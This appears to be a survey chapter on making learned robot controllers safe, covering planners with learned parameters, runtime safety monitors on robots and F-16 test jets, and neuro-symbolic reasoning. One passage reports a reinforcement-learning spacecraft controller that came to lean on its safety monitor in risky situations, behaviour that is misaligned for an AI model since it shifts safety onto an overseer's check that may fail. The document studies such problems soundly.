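Finally, the researchers trained a small neural network to recognise the type of segment from the laser readings. While the robot drives, the network classifies each new reading. The software uses the most common result from the last few moments, so one odd reading does not cause a switch. The planner then loads the list for that type of segment.

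With the learned settings, the robot completed every run and averaged 43 seconds for the whole maze, 9 seconds faster than the human drive. Along the curved walls it took 9.4 seconds, compared with 30.2 on the default settings. In the corridor, the robot failed eight of ten runs on the default settings, getting stuck and colliding with something during its built-in recovery manoeuvres. When Xiao and colleagues fitted a single list of settings to the whole drive, so that the robot no longer switched between lists, it failed in 29 of 30 runs through the three harder areas.

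The robot learned and drove in the same maze, so this experiment shows little about how it would drive in new places. In a second experiment, another robot with a different planner learned from 17 seconds of a person driving it down an office hallway. Roboticists had spent several days tuning that robot by hand. The learned settings reproduced the person's commands more closely than the hand-tuned ones, with an error of 0.067 against 0.094. This comparison is biased toward the learned settings because the search had minimised the same error, but the researchers also judged that the robot drove better with them.

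### Interventions, ratings and trial and error

Recording a full drive is wasteful if the robot already handles most of a course. *APPL* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which a person follows the robot and takes over only where it fails or drives badly. On one course, four short interventions were enough and produced faster driving than a full demonstration, probably because the human had driven too cautiously in the easy places during the demonstration.

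This version also needs a fallback for when the learned settings don't fit. Its classifier gives a confidence score with each answer, and below 0.8 the robot returns to the default settings. In simulation, a robot that had no such fallback and had learned only from the two outright failures took 31% longer than one on default settings, because it used settings for tight spots everywhere.

*APPLE* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) lets people who do not want to take control of a moving robot tune its planner by watching it and pressing a button when the driving looks bad. A network learns to predict the person's rating of each list of settings, and the robot uses the list with the highest predicted rating. Training on the real robot took about half an hour. The software counted silence as approval, so it would have recorded bad driving as approved whenever the supervisor looked away.

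*APPLR* (Xu, Dhamankar and colleagues, 2020) tunes the planner without human help. A network trains in 250 simulated obstacle courses, choosing new planner settings every two seconds. Its reward favours progress and penalises delay and closeness to obstacles. Unlike the versions that match settings to the current surroundings, the network can plan ahead, for instance by slowing before a turn to leave it faster.

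The table gives average times for a real Jackal on courses made of obstacles such as cardboard boxes. Times cannot be compared across courses. In the first three rows, the researchers gave any failed run a fixed penalty time. The last row leaves out one run in which the default settings failed.

| What the robot learned from | Course | Default settings | Learned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full drive | Same as in training | 107.1 s | 43.4 s |
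| Four interventions | Same as in training | 134.0 s | 70.6 s |
| Four interventions | New | 109.2 s | 59.0 s |
| Ratings | Same as in training | 143.1 s | 75.2 s |
| Ratings | New | 150.5 s | 83.9 s |
| Reinforcement learning in simulation | New | 72.8 s | 34.4 s |

Learned settings roughly halved the time on every course, including new ones, although at least one new course only rearranged the kinds of obstacle found in training. However, the manufacturer's settings are easy to beat. In *APPLV*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked an expert to write rules that choose settings based on corridor width and obstacle density. On 300 new simulated courses, the robot reached its goal more often with these rules than with the reinforcement learning version, whichever of four planners it used.

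Tuning also can't make a planner do more than its design allows. In the first simulations by Xu and colleagues, reinforcement learning significantly beat the default settings in 57% of the easy courses but only 28% of the difficult ones. They suspect DWA had reached its limit on the difficult courses, and only a different planner, perhaps an end-to-end one, would do better.

Lu and colleagues' method replaces the small network with a vision-language model, a large network trained on images and text. The model takes an overhead picture of the robot's surroundings and outputs settings for the planner. It needs about 0.4 seconds to produce them, far too long for steering, but the planner keeps issuing commands in the meantime. With two of the four planners, a real Jackal completed all six runs, while the older reinforcement learning version completed one in six with one of those planners and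 none with the other. The model ran on a separate server, so if an enemy jammed the radio link, the robot would have to keep driving with its last settings.

Other groups keep extending the idea. *D3DWA* (2026), for example, describes a network that also adjusts how far ahead DWA predicts.

### Other places to put the learning

In APPL, learning supplies θ, the planner's settings. In RoMan, ARL's two-armed robot, it supplies part of x, the planner's picture of the situation, by recognising objects. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Army researchers test human-like robots* (2019) lists what a robot must work out when a soldier tells it to clear a path: which objects matter, where to grip each one and with what hand shape, and whether to lift, push or pull. Bad settings make a planner too aggressive or too cautious, but a misidentified object gives it false information about its surroundings,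 as a shadow might give the nuclear-store rover.

ARL's off-road work uses learning for both the planner's input, x, and its parameters. AlphaTruck's learned terrain labeller supplies part of x. The terrain values that some ARL robots learn from human drives are parameters in the APPL sense, because they set how much a hand-written planner favours grass or road.

Official accounts of larger vehicles are less specific. The U.S. Army reported in 2025 that ARL's vehicles could drive themselves through dense vegetation "at operational speeds", but did not specify which parts of the software had learned to do so. DARPA's statement that RACER vehicles adapt to new terrain in about a day implies that some part of them learns from data. It is unclear from the statement whether that part labels the ground, sets parameters or steers the vehicle. The difference matters for assurance because, after a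 day's adaptation, an engineer could read through a few new lists of settings but not a retrained end-to-end network.

### How much of the robot's behaviour people can explain

Xiao and colleagues argue that people can still explain an APPL robot's behaviour, because each parameter has a role that an engineer designed. That is true of the planner. If a Jackal moves slowly, an engineer can find the speed limit of 0.25 metres per second in its log, but not the reason the network classified the surroundings as a narrow corridor. The opaque step has therefore moved from choosing the motion to choosing the settings.

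This matters more in some versions than in others. The robot in the maze had four lists of eight numbers, and an engineer could read all 32 before the robot moved. At worst, its classifier could load the wrong list. The reinforcement learning version picks from a continuous range, so nobody can review its choices in advance, and the version by Lu and colleagues depends on a model with about three billion weights. An engineer can still say what each setting does, but has to check the ranges to know what the robot might do next.

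### Evidence on collisions

The case for safety has some experimental support. In *Machine Learning Methods for Local Motion Planning* (2021), Xu, Xiao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an end-to-end network and two parameter-setting networks on the same simulated courses, then tested them on a real Jackal robot. Each parameter-setting version completed all nine of its runs. The end-to-end version completed all three runs on the easy course, one of three on the medium course and none on the hard one.

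In the simulations, the robots with learned settings came within 30 centimetres of an obstacle about as often as a robot on default settings, even though the researchers had left the collision penalty out of their training and relied on the planner to avoid obstacles. This is good evidence that the planner gives protection that an end-to-end network lacks. But the study counted close approaches rather than impacts, and matching the default settings is a weaker result than avoiding collisions.

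The 2020 reinforcement learning paper goes further, saying that learning to set a planner's parameters "effectively eliminates" catastrophic failures such as collisions. Later results from Lu and colleagues contradict this. In their simulations, robots using that method collided in 5.5% to 11.9% of runs, depending on the planner.

Their results for a planner called TEB, whose code was the same throughout, show how much the settings matter. The robot collided in 0.6% of runs with the expert's rules and in 0.8% with their vision-language model, trained to imitate good settings. After they trained the same model further by reinforcement learning, the robot collided in 8.9% of runs, although the reward included a penalty for collisions. Timeouts fell from 9.2% of runs to 0.7%, so the success rate stayed at about 90%, but most failures were now crashes.

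### A safety margin that is too small

The inflation radius is a setting that can weaken a planner's protection. Navigation software often treats the robot as a point on a map and enlarges the obstacles to compensate. *Inflation Layer Parameters*, part of the documentation for Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation package, describes a cost that is highest next to an obstacle and falls with distance, out to the radius the user sets.

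Suppose a robot is 40 centimetres wide and learning sets the radius for enlarging obstacles to 2 centimetres. The map then marks only a thin strip beside a wall as blocked. A path that takes the robot's centre 5 centimetres from the wall looks free, although it would put the robot's side 15 centimetres inside the wall. The planner will take this path unless it also compares the robot's full outline with the map.

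Learning has produced margins this small. Of the seven lists of settings that Wang and colleagues used, one had a radius of 2 centimetres and another had 1 centimetre, instead of the default 30. They note that a robot using the 2-centimetre list drives well in tight spaces. That list was available to their real robot, which completed its courses. The planner's other checks probably kept the robot clear of the boxes.

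When a human drives through a narrow gap, a planner with a wide margin may find no way through and stop. Shrinking the margin makes the planner's commands match the human's, and the search tunes the margin like any other parameter, although this one, unlike the others, is there for safety. The search therefore favors a smaller margin exactly where the obstacles are closest.

A fixed check can catch the error. Nav2 logs an error if the inflation radius is smaller than the inscribed radius, which is the distance from the robot's centre to the nearest point on its edge. An inflation radius that passes may still be too small for a long robot, whose corners swing out when it turns. *Inflation Costmap Plugin*, the ROS documentation for a related package, describes a zone around obstacles in which whether the robot collides depends on which way it is facing.

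### The condition behind the guarantee

The APPL papers say that the hybrid inherits the planner's guarantees. But Xu and colleagues describe those guarantees as holding under parameters that someone has tuned for the robot's environment, and APPL changes those parameters. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey, warns that poor adaptation may make a planner unsafe or too cautious.

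The inheritance is valid under a condition that can be stated exactly. Let X be a set of situations, S a set of permitted settings, and π the learned rule that picks settings. Call a command safe if it avoids a collision and leaves the robot in a situation that is still in X. Then:

If a conventional planner produces a safe plan for every situation in a given range, with any settings from a fixed set, then a learned model can choose the settings for each situation. As long as it picks only from that set, the plan will be safe in every situation in the range.

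A robot that starts in X will then never collide, whatever the network does, and we can know this without understanding or predicting the network. Software can enforce the condition on π by rejecting any setting outside S. It is harder to show that every setting in S is safe in every situation in X. Testing each setting separately is not enough, because the robot may switch settings in the middle of a manoeuvre. If the margin jumps from 10 to 40 centimetres while the robot is 20 centimetres from a wall, the planner may find no acceptable command and start a recovery manoeuvre, which is how the Jackal collided in the corridor.

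The APPL papers limit the settings but do not prove that the limits are safe. One version, by Wang and colleagues, can choose any radius from 10 to 60 centimetres, and the lower end of that range would be too small for the 40-centimetre robot in the example.

The proof would also cover only the information the planner has. If an obstacle is missing from the map, or the robot slips off its planned path, the real situation is outside X. *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Planner Parameter Tuning* (2025) notes that tuning a planner's parameters cannot by itself remove such tracking errors. In the physical trials by Lu and colleagues, small errors in the robot's estimate of its position distorted the maps that two of the planners relied on, and most of those runs failed. For such cases, Nav2 includes a separate collision monitor that bypasses the map and the planner, reads the sensors directly,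 and can slow or stop the robot.

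## Putting a verified safety monitor around an opaque controller

Nav2's collision monitor can stop a robot regardless of its planner's output, and engineers can put a similar monitor around an end-to-end network. This approach, called runtime assurance, uses software to check a controller's commands while the machine is running and to replace or alter any that would break a safety condition. The network can remain a black box as long as engineers can verify the software around it.

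The idea also works with human controllers. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on the method, describes a training flight over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio for the pilot to recover. Then an automatic system called Auto GCAS, which the Air Force had begun fitting in 2014, calculated that the jet was about to hit the ground. Without any information about why the jet was diving, it rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

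A monitor must check whether the machine will still be able to obey a rule later, as well as whether it is breaking the rule now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. Engineers therefore define a safe set of situations from which the machine can keep obeying the rule indefinitely, given how hard it can brake and turn. The monitor must keep the machine inside that set.

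### Switching to a backup

The Simplex architecture, which engineers developed in the 1990s, does this with a switch. One controller normally drives, a second and usually much simpler one stands by as a backup, and a monitor applies this rule:

command = the network's command, if it keeps the machine in the safe set; otherwise the backup's command

Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance, but for complicated machines this is often impractical or gives a set much smaller than the true one. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup many times a second. Each simulation starts with the network's next command, then switches to the backup. If the simulated machine reaches a state known to be safe, such as standing still, without breaking a rule on the way, the monitor lets the command through.

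With this method, even the backup can be a black box. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the monitor checks each plan the backup proposes, and if a new plan fails, the machine follows the last plan that passed. Engineers have to verify the check, regardless of what produces the plans.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested a Simplex monitor on a wheeled robot meant for city deliveries, which had to stay within 1 metre of its path. The backup controller was a simple formula that steers towards a point further along the path. It took a laptop about 100 minutes to calculate where one version of the backup could recover safely. While the robot was driving, the monitor predicted where the main controller's command would take it, and switched to the backup before the robot could reach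 a place from which recovery was not certain.

In 4,000 simulated runs, the researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. The robot never strayed more than 98 centimetres, although the monitor predicted the robot's motion only a twentieth of a second ahead. But the simulation used the same equations as the monitor. With the same prediction time, the real robot strayed by as much as 11 metres, because the equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Predicting half a second ahead prevented most violations, and at three-quarters of a second the robot stayed within 70 centimetres.

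Jäger and colleagues then had a network trained by imitation drive the robot, with the monitor set to look 0.6 seconds ahead. In three runs on an urban course, the robot strayed by at most 41 centimetres, and the monitor took over briefly about once per run. The network drove well most of the time, so the tests with deliberate faults were harder for the monitor. The proof covers only the idealised robot, and in those tests a look-ahead time found by trial and error kept the real robot on its path.

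### Changing the command as little as possible

A switch can be abrupt, for instance if the backup always brakes as hard as it can. An optimising filter instead sends the motors the safe command closest to the one the network chose. To build one, engineers define a safety margin h, which is positive when the machine is inside its limits and zero at the edge. They then require

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that they choose. The margin may shrink no faster than α times its current size. The machine can therefore approach a limit quickly from far away but only slowly from nearby, and at the limit itself the margin cannot shrink at all. If the machine always has some command available that meets this condition, h is a control barrier function.

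Many times a second, the filter solves the problem

minimise ‖u − u_net‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here u_net is the network's command and u is the one the motors receive. A model of the machine predicts how u affects h. If the network's command already meets the condition, the solution is u = u_net.

Suppose a rover is driving straight at a wall and must stay 1 metre away. If d is its distance from the wall in metres, the margin is h = d − 1, and it shrinks at the rover's speed, v. With α = 0.5 per second, the condition becomes

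v ≤ 0.5(d − 1)

Suppose the network always commands 3 metres per second, the rover's top speed. At 8 metres from the wall the limit is 3.5 metres per second, so the command goes through unchanged. At 5 metres the monitor cuts the command to 2 metres per second, and at 2 metres it cuts it to 0.5. The rover keeps slowing and never reaches the 1-metre line.

This version treats speed as something the rover can change instantly. If the rover can brake at no more than 1.5 metres per second squared, α = 0.5 is just low enough. With α = 2, the filter would allow full speed until the rover was 2.5 metres from the wall. It would then need 3 metres to stop, and would hit the wall. Hobbs and colleagues avoid this in a similar example by including braking in the margin. For the rover, with a as its hardest braking, their margin becomes

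h = 2a(d − 1) − v²

which is positive only while the rover can still stop before the line.

A Simplex monitor would let the network drive the same rover at 3 metres per second until it was 4 metres from the wall, and then apply the brakes fully. The filter with α = 0.5 starts to slow the rover at 7 metres, which gives a smoother ride but leaves the network less freedom.

The two groups disagree about how smoothly filters work in practice. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter, a rapid flicker between commands, with switching, and present filters as the solution. In their tutorial's simulation of both methods on a simple vehicle, the filter intervened more gradually. Jäger and colleagues write that filters also chatter near the edge of the safe set, and can fail to find any permitted command when conditions conflict. They tested only a switch, so their criticism of filters draws on other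 people's work. A switch can avoid much of the chatter by keeping the backup active until the machine is well clear of the limit.

### A guarantee that holds for any controller

The rover's speed limit does not depend on anything about the network, including its size and how well it was trained. As long as the model and the measurements are right, the rover stays at least a metre from the wall. As with the guarantee for planners with learned settings, engineers can show this without understanding or predicting the network.

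Verified safety monitors are the strongest argument against requiring every controller to be interpretable. A monitor limits what the controller can do but leaves its decisions opaque, whereas designs that combine neural networks with logical rules try to make the decisions more readable. As with the Jackal's planner, engineers can use a log to explain the monitor's part in each command, but not the network's.

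The design also makes the main controller easier to change. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers don't have to verify the monitor again when they alter the controller. A RACER vehicle that relearns new terrain in a day could therefore keep its existing monitor. Its engineers would still have to check that the monitor's model of braking held on the new ground, since a vehicle needs more room to stop on mud than on gravel.

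The same tutorial says that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller when they use a monitor. One reason is that a poor network would constantly run into the monitor's limits. The monitor would then do much of the driving at the edge of the safe set, where errors in its model matter most.

### Guardrails on a fighter jet

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe what they believe is the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. Their system, Guardrails, flew on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 the Air Force modified to test flight software. It supervised a human pilot, not a neural network, and the researchers had the pilot try to break the limits.

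Guardrails blends two commands. It repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and finds the smallest safety margin h along the way. Then it calculates

u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

The number β sets how early the backup comes in. The pilot has control when h is large and λ is close to 0, and control passes to the backup as h falls to 0 and λ rises to 1. An optimising filter for the same manoeuvre would have to calculate how every small change in the jet's state would alter the whole simulated turn, which requires a lot of computation when the model has many variables.

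Guardrails went through 14 tests on five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. In one, the jet had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and it did so even when the pilot tried to fly past both limits. In another, the pilot flew straight at an invisible fence. Guardrails banked the jet until it was flying alongside the fence, then spent about 25 seconds countering the pilot's attempts to roll towards it. The longest test lasted ten minutes and combined a fence, an altitude floor and limits on g-force.

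Singletary and colleagues count every test as a success, but the jet exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails enforced these limits only by capping the command, on the assumption that the jet would follow it with a simple delay. The real controls responded in a more complicated way and overshot. The jet also bounced gently when the pilot kept pushing against the altitude floor, because the designers chose to leave the pilot some control even there.

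All the guarantees apply to a simplified jet, which the equations treat as a single point flying through still air. The real jet did not cross the fence or the altitude limits, which is good evidence that the simplification was close enough for those tests.

A pilot trying to break the rules tests a monitor harder than most networks would. The proof also covers networks whose commands do not jump when the jet's state changes slightly. But a network can change its commands many times a second in patterns no human hand could produce, and only flights with a network would show how the jet's controls respond.

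### Learned controllers in the laboratory and in the air

The Air Force Research Laboratory has put monitors around learned controllers, though so far only on the ground. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) describe the three-year STARS programme in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*. The programme uses reinforcement learning to train networks to fly one spacecraft around another and inspect it.

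The STARS monitor enforces 14 constraints together. The spacecraft must slow down as it approaches the other spacecraft, keep its sensors from pointing at the sun, and hold enough charge in its battery. It must also stay on a path that would not lead to a collision if its thrusters failed. An optimising filter handles most constraints, and a switch handles those that do not fit the barrier condition, such as the limit on total fuel.

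Spacecraft processors are often a decade or more behind those on the ground, so the team checked whether the monitor would run fast enough. Most versions took less than 2 milliseconds on commercial and radiation-tolerant processors, and the controller needs a command at most once every 100 milliseconds. In laboratory tests with small drones in place of spacecraft, the network kept performing its task and stayed within its constraints.

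In one STARS experiment, the monitor was active during training and the reward carried no penalty for its interventions. The network came to depend on the monitor in risky situations instead of learning to behave safely. Such a network would probably be more dangerous than an ordinary one if the monitor failed. Penalizing the network for each intervention during training reduces this dependence.

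Learned controllers first flew the X-62A in December 2022 as part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, according to the agency's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Programs from four developers each flew the jet against simulated opponents, with a safety pilot on board to take over if necessary. The team found no major problems, but the jet did not always behave as it had in simulation.

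In September 2023 the AI-controlled jet fought mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). The safety pilots could disengage the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that the team wrote safety algorithms for the AI and that, according to DARPA, the jet never broke the norms human pilots follow for safe flight.

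These flights show that learned software can fly a fighter through hard manoeuvres under supervision, but they are too few to show that it could do so unsupervised. Even if all 21 of the programme's test flights had been dogfights, software that needed intervention on one flight in ten would still have had about an 11% chance of completing them all without any.

Over those 21 flights the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, sometimes producing a new version within a day. No one could repeat a full verification at that pace. A separate monitor would make such changes easier to accept, but only if the monitor stayed unchanged. Kohler does not say how many of the changed lines were in the safeguards.

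Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force Test Pilot School, told reporters that there was then no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning. Breaking Defense links the difficulty to the opacity of such software. Runtime assurance may offer a way, since ASTM has published a standard for using it in uncrewed aircraft.

### Errors in the monitor's information

Jäger and colleagues' robot left its path because the monitor's model was wrong. Wrong measurements can cause the same kind of failure. If the rover's scanner overstates every distance by 1 metre, the filter will let the rover creep right up to the wall, because its calculation, though correct, is for a wall 1 metre further away than the real one.

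Measurements may also come from a neural network, which the monitor's proof does not cover. If a network processing camera images fails to detect a glass door, the filter receives no distance to the door and lets the rover drive into it, unless a different kind of sensor detects the glass.

Auto GCAS could crash the aircraft if it acted on bad data. For example, a faulty navigation unit might cause it to roll the jet upside down and then "pull up" into the ground. Its designers therefore added tests of the systems that supply its data, and Auto GCAS does not act if one of those systems has failed. This prevents a dangerous manoeuvre but leaves the pilot without protection until the fault clears.

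Engineers can allow for errors up to a known size. They add a disturbance w to the model, representing effects such as wind or wheel slip, and require the machine to stay safe for every value of w in a stated range. If the rover's scanner may be wrong by up to 20 centimetres, the filter can subtract 20 centimetres from every reading. The rover will then usually stop further from the wall than it needs to.

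### Dangers that nobody wrote down

A monitor enforces only the limits it is given. During some of the Guardrails tests, the jet lost speed rapidly, which can be dangerous, but speed was not one of the monitored limits. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on the jet's pitch and the angle at which its wings meet the air.

A machine can also stay safe but fail at its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) presents a monitor that checks the mission as well as safety. A simulated car had to pass certain checkpoints, keep out of restricted areas and reach its goal on limited fuel. Tsai and Hariri corrupted its high-level commands so that, for example, it would skip a checkpoint without any danger of a crash. The monitor predicted several steps ahead and rejected any command that would endanger the car or make the mission impossible.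 The table gives the share of runs in which the car completed its mission.

| Source of commands | No monitor | Simplex monitor for vehicle safety | Monitor for vehicle and mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based planner (108 runs each) | 44% | 44% | 73% |
| Learned controller (36 runs each) | 28% | 25% | 75% |

The monitors that covered only the vehicle detected none of the mission faults because they didn't have the checkpoints or the fuel budget. The learned controller was trained on ordinary highway driving, not these missions, so much of its improvement came from information that only the new monitor had.

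Constraints on checkpoints and fuel are also easy to state exactly. An order to avoid frightening civilians is much harder to express as a margin h, and a monitor cannot enforce the order until someone expresses it that way. Hazard analysis, the source of the first STARS constraints, helps engineers identify constraints but cannot show that they have found them all.

### Too much caution

Operators may turn off a monitor that intervenes without good reason. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. The designers ranked "do no harm" as their first requirement, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. This order makes sense even for a collision-avoidance system, because it can't prevent collisions if pilots have turned it off.

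To find out what counts as interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they set a threshold of 1.5 seconds before recovery becomes impossible. If Auto GCAS waits until less time than that remains, an alert pilot will normally have pulled up already. For low flying, pilots can choose a setting with smaller buffers, which gives less protection.

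Excess caution reduces the performance of a robot with no pilot. When Tsai and Hariri ran their monitor without any faults, it rejected 1% to 11% of good commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. Guardrails began to act well above the altitude floor, taking control from the pilot earlier than necessary. Engineers can reduce such caution with a more accurate model or a better backup. Simply shrinking the buffers reduces protection against errors.

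### Finding a safe fallback

Runtime assurance also needs a safe fallback for the machine. A ground robot can often stop, but stopping is dangerous on a railway crossing or under fire. An aeroplane can't stop in flight, so it may circle in clear air instead. A spacecraft near another one can enter an orbit that carries it around the other without using fuel.

A good monitor can still fail if its fallback is poor. Tsai and Hariri examined 30 runs in which the mission failed despite their monitor. The fallback, which slowed the car and kept it in its lane, had activated in all 30 but was not enough. In 24 of them the car itself became unsafe, and dense traffic contributed in 21. Intervening earlier, as a safe-distance rule for cars does, would leave the fallback more room.

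Two simultaneous dangers may call for different fallbacks. Suppose an aircraft is about to hit the ground and cross a boundary into forbidden airspace. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would, so it might avoid the ground but enter the forbidden airspace. A single integrated monitor could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

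## Combining neural networks with logical rules

Unlike a safety monitor, neuro-symbolic AI is meant to make a machine's decisions readable. In the usual design, a neural network turns sensor data into symbols such as "school bus" or "red light", each with a probability. A logic program, which is a list of facts and if-then rules, then draws conclusions from the symbols and can show the steps.

*Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications* (Hagos and Rawat, 2024) explains why engineers want to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Networks learn complex patterns from data, which symbolic reasoning struggles to do, but they often lack the explicit knowledge that symbolic reasoning handles well. The proposed rover for a nuclear waste store divides its work in a similar way. Adding probabilities lets the rules account for the network's uncertainty.

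### A rule about school buses

Suppose a delivery vehicle has the rule "stop if the chance of a school bus within 100 metres exceeds 5 percent". Its camera network finds two objects within that distance. It gives object A a 0.04 chance of being a school bus and object B a 0.10 chance. In ProbLog, a programming language that combines logic with probability, an engineer could write:

```
0.04 :: bus(a).
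0.10 :: bus(b).
bus_near :- bus(a).
bus_near :- bus(b).
```

The top two lines are facts with their probabilities. The other two are rules, in which ":-" means "if". To find the probability that a bus is near, ProbLog considers every combination of true and false facts and adds up the probabilities of those in which the rules imply that a bus is near.

| Object A | Object B | Chance | Is a bus near? |
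|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | Bus | 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.004 | Yes |
| Bus | Not a bus | 0.04 × 0.90 = 0.036 | Yes |
| Not a bus | Bus | 0.96 × 0.10 = 0.096 | Yes |
| Not a bus | Not a bus | 0.96 × 0.90 = 0.864 | No |

The three "yes" rows add up to 0.136. A shorter way to get the same answer is 1 − 0.96 × 0.90. The total, 13.6 percent, is more than 5 percent, so the vehicle stops.

An inspector can read the whole chain of reasoning and work out what the vehicle would have done in another case. Without object B, for example, the chance would have been 4 percent and the vehicle would have driven on. At least the part of the system that applies the rule is therefore fully interpretable.

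The multiplication assumes that the facts are independent, which may be false. Suppose the network gives objects A and B each a 0.03 chance of being part of a bus. The program calculates 1 − 0.97² = 0.059 and stops the vehicle. But if A and B are two ends of one long vehicle behind a tree, either both are parts of a bus or neither is, and the true chance is 0.03. That mistake only causes an unnecessary stop. It would be more dangerous to multiply a 1 in 100 chance that one camera fails by the same chance for another and get 1 in 10,000, because fog could blind both at once.

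Now suppose object B really is a school bus, but the network wrongly gives each object a 0.001 chance of being one. The program calculates 1 − 0.999² ≈ 0.002, and the vehicle drives on. The proof is as valid and as easy to read as before, even though the network's estimate is wrong.

### Training the network through the rules

The vehicle's network has to learn what a school bus looks like. Engineers could train it separately on labelled pictures of buses or together with the rules. DeepProbLog, an extension of ProbLog, allows joint training by letting a network supply the probabilities of facts. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) designed it to learn from final answers alone. For the delivery vehicle, someone would label each recorded scene "bus near" or "no bus near" without marking which object was the bus.

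Training on one scene goes as follows:

1. The network examines each object and outputs the probabilities p_A and p_B.
2. ProbLog collects the rules that bear on the question and compiles them into a form that a computer can evaluate by adding and multiplying. Here the result is P = p_A + (1 − p_A) × p_B.
3. The software compares P with the label and calculates a loss, L, which is large when P is far from the right answer.
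4. It calculates how much P would change with each of the network's outputs. For the scene above, ∂P/∂p_A = 1 − p_B = 0.90 and ∂P/∂p_B = 1 − p_A = 0.96.
5. The usual training algorithm for neural networks carries these figures back to the weights.

For one object, with output p, the effect of a weight w on the loss is

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂P × ∂P/∂p × ∂p/∂w

The logic program supplies the first two factors, and the network supplies the last. If the label is "bus near", this step raises both probabilities, even if one of the objects is a bakery van. Other scenes correct the error because bakery vans also appear in scenes labeled "no bus near".

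The logic program never uses the network's weights, and the network never uses the rules. Manhaeve and colleagues write that each side treats "the other as a black box". In a longer version of the paper, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues complain that experts in a field can neither understand nor modify deep networks. Their method lets such experts modify the rules, but the network inside the system remains as opaque as any other.

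The method works well on small problems. In one experiment, a network learned to read handwritten digits from pairs of images labelled only with their sum, so pictures of a 3 and a 5 were labelled 8. The combined system learned faster and scored higher than an ordinary network that had to choose among the 19 possible sums. After training on single digits, it could also add three-digit numbers, which the ordinary network could not do. It was somewhat less accurate on these longer numbers because misreading any digit makes the sum wrong.

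Training from final answers would suit an army with few labelled examples. The U.S. Army's *AI research helps Soldiers navigate complex situations* (2020) describes research on recognising events made up of simpler ones, such as several people in a crowd of tourists coordinating their photographs of a building for reconnaissance. In tests on city sounds, a system built on DeepProbLog was more than twice as accurate as a two-stage neural network. A related system needed a hundredth of the usual labelling. Lance Kaplan of the Army Research Laboratory called the research "still in its infancy", and these systems only recognised events and did not control a machine.

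### ANSR and the search for parked cars

DARPA has funded two programmes that aim to take such methods much further. It announced the earlier one in *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022). According to the announcement, runtime assurance keeps a machine safe, but a brittle network triggers the fallback so often that the mission suffers. ANSR is meant to produce controllers that rarely trigger it.

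Its hypothesis is that several weaknesses of machine learning arise because networks cannot use background knowledge and treat each set of data as unrelated to the rest. DARPA expects hybrids that can acquire symbols and reason with them at scale to cope better with new situations and to provide evidence for assurance. DARPA's *ANSR*, the programme's web page, defines a system as trustworthy if it is

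- robust to changes in its surroundings and to an adversary's interference;
- supported by a framework that gathers and analyses evidence about safety and risk;
- predictable with respect to some specification.

A black box could in principle meet these three conditions, because none of them requires that a person can understand the system. However, DARPA also planned to assess "transparency and predictability".

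The plan gave teams 18 months to develop separate abilities in simulation, then 15 months to join them into a complete mission, and a final 15 months for live exercises. In the final mission, a soldier marks an area of a city and a drone explores it alone, working out who and what is there. DARPA aimed for a tenfold improvement over existing systems and a performance loss of less than 5 percent when testers altered the scene.

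DARPA based its confidence on earlier small studies. In one, a machine learned to control itself with short programs that people could read and verify, and it avoided crashes in unfamiliar surroundings. In another, symbolic reasoning corrected a network's estimates of how objects were positioned, and in several cases accuracy rose 30 to 40 percent above the baseline.

ANSR has since produced results in simulation. *NEUSIS* (Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone that searches a simulated neighbourhood, 500 metres on each side, for particular cars, such as a red SUV. It has five minutes and must stay out of forbidden zones. Neural networks find cars in the camera images and classify their type and colour. A symbolic model of the neighbourhood combines these sightings over time and discards impossible ones, such as a car inside a wall. Conventional planners then decide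 where to search next.

The drone found 62 percent of its targets, compared with 30 percent for a system made from existing parts. Without the symbolic model, it found 40 percent. This is good evidence that explicit knowledge can correct some of a network's errors. But the symbolic model made almost no difference when Cai and colleagues paired it with the older planner, so its benefit depends on the rest of the system.

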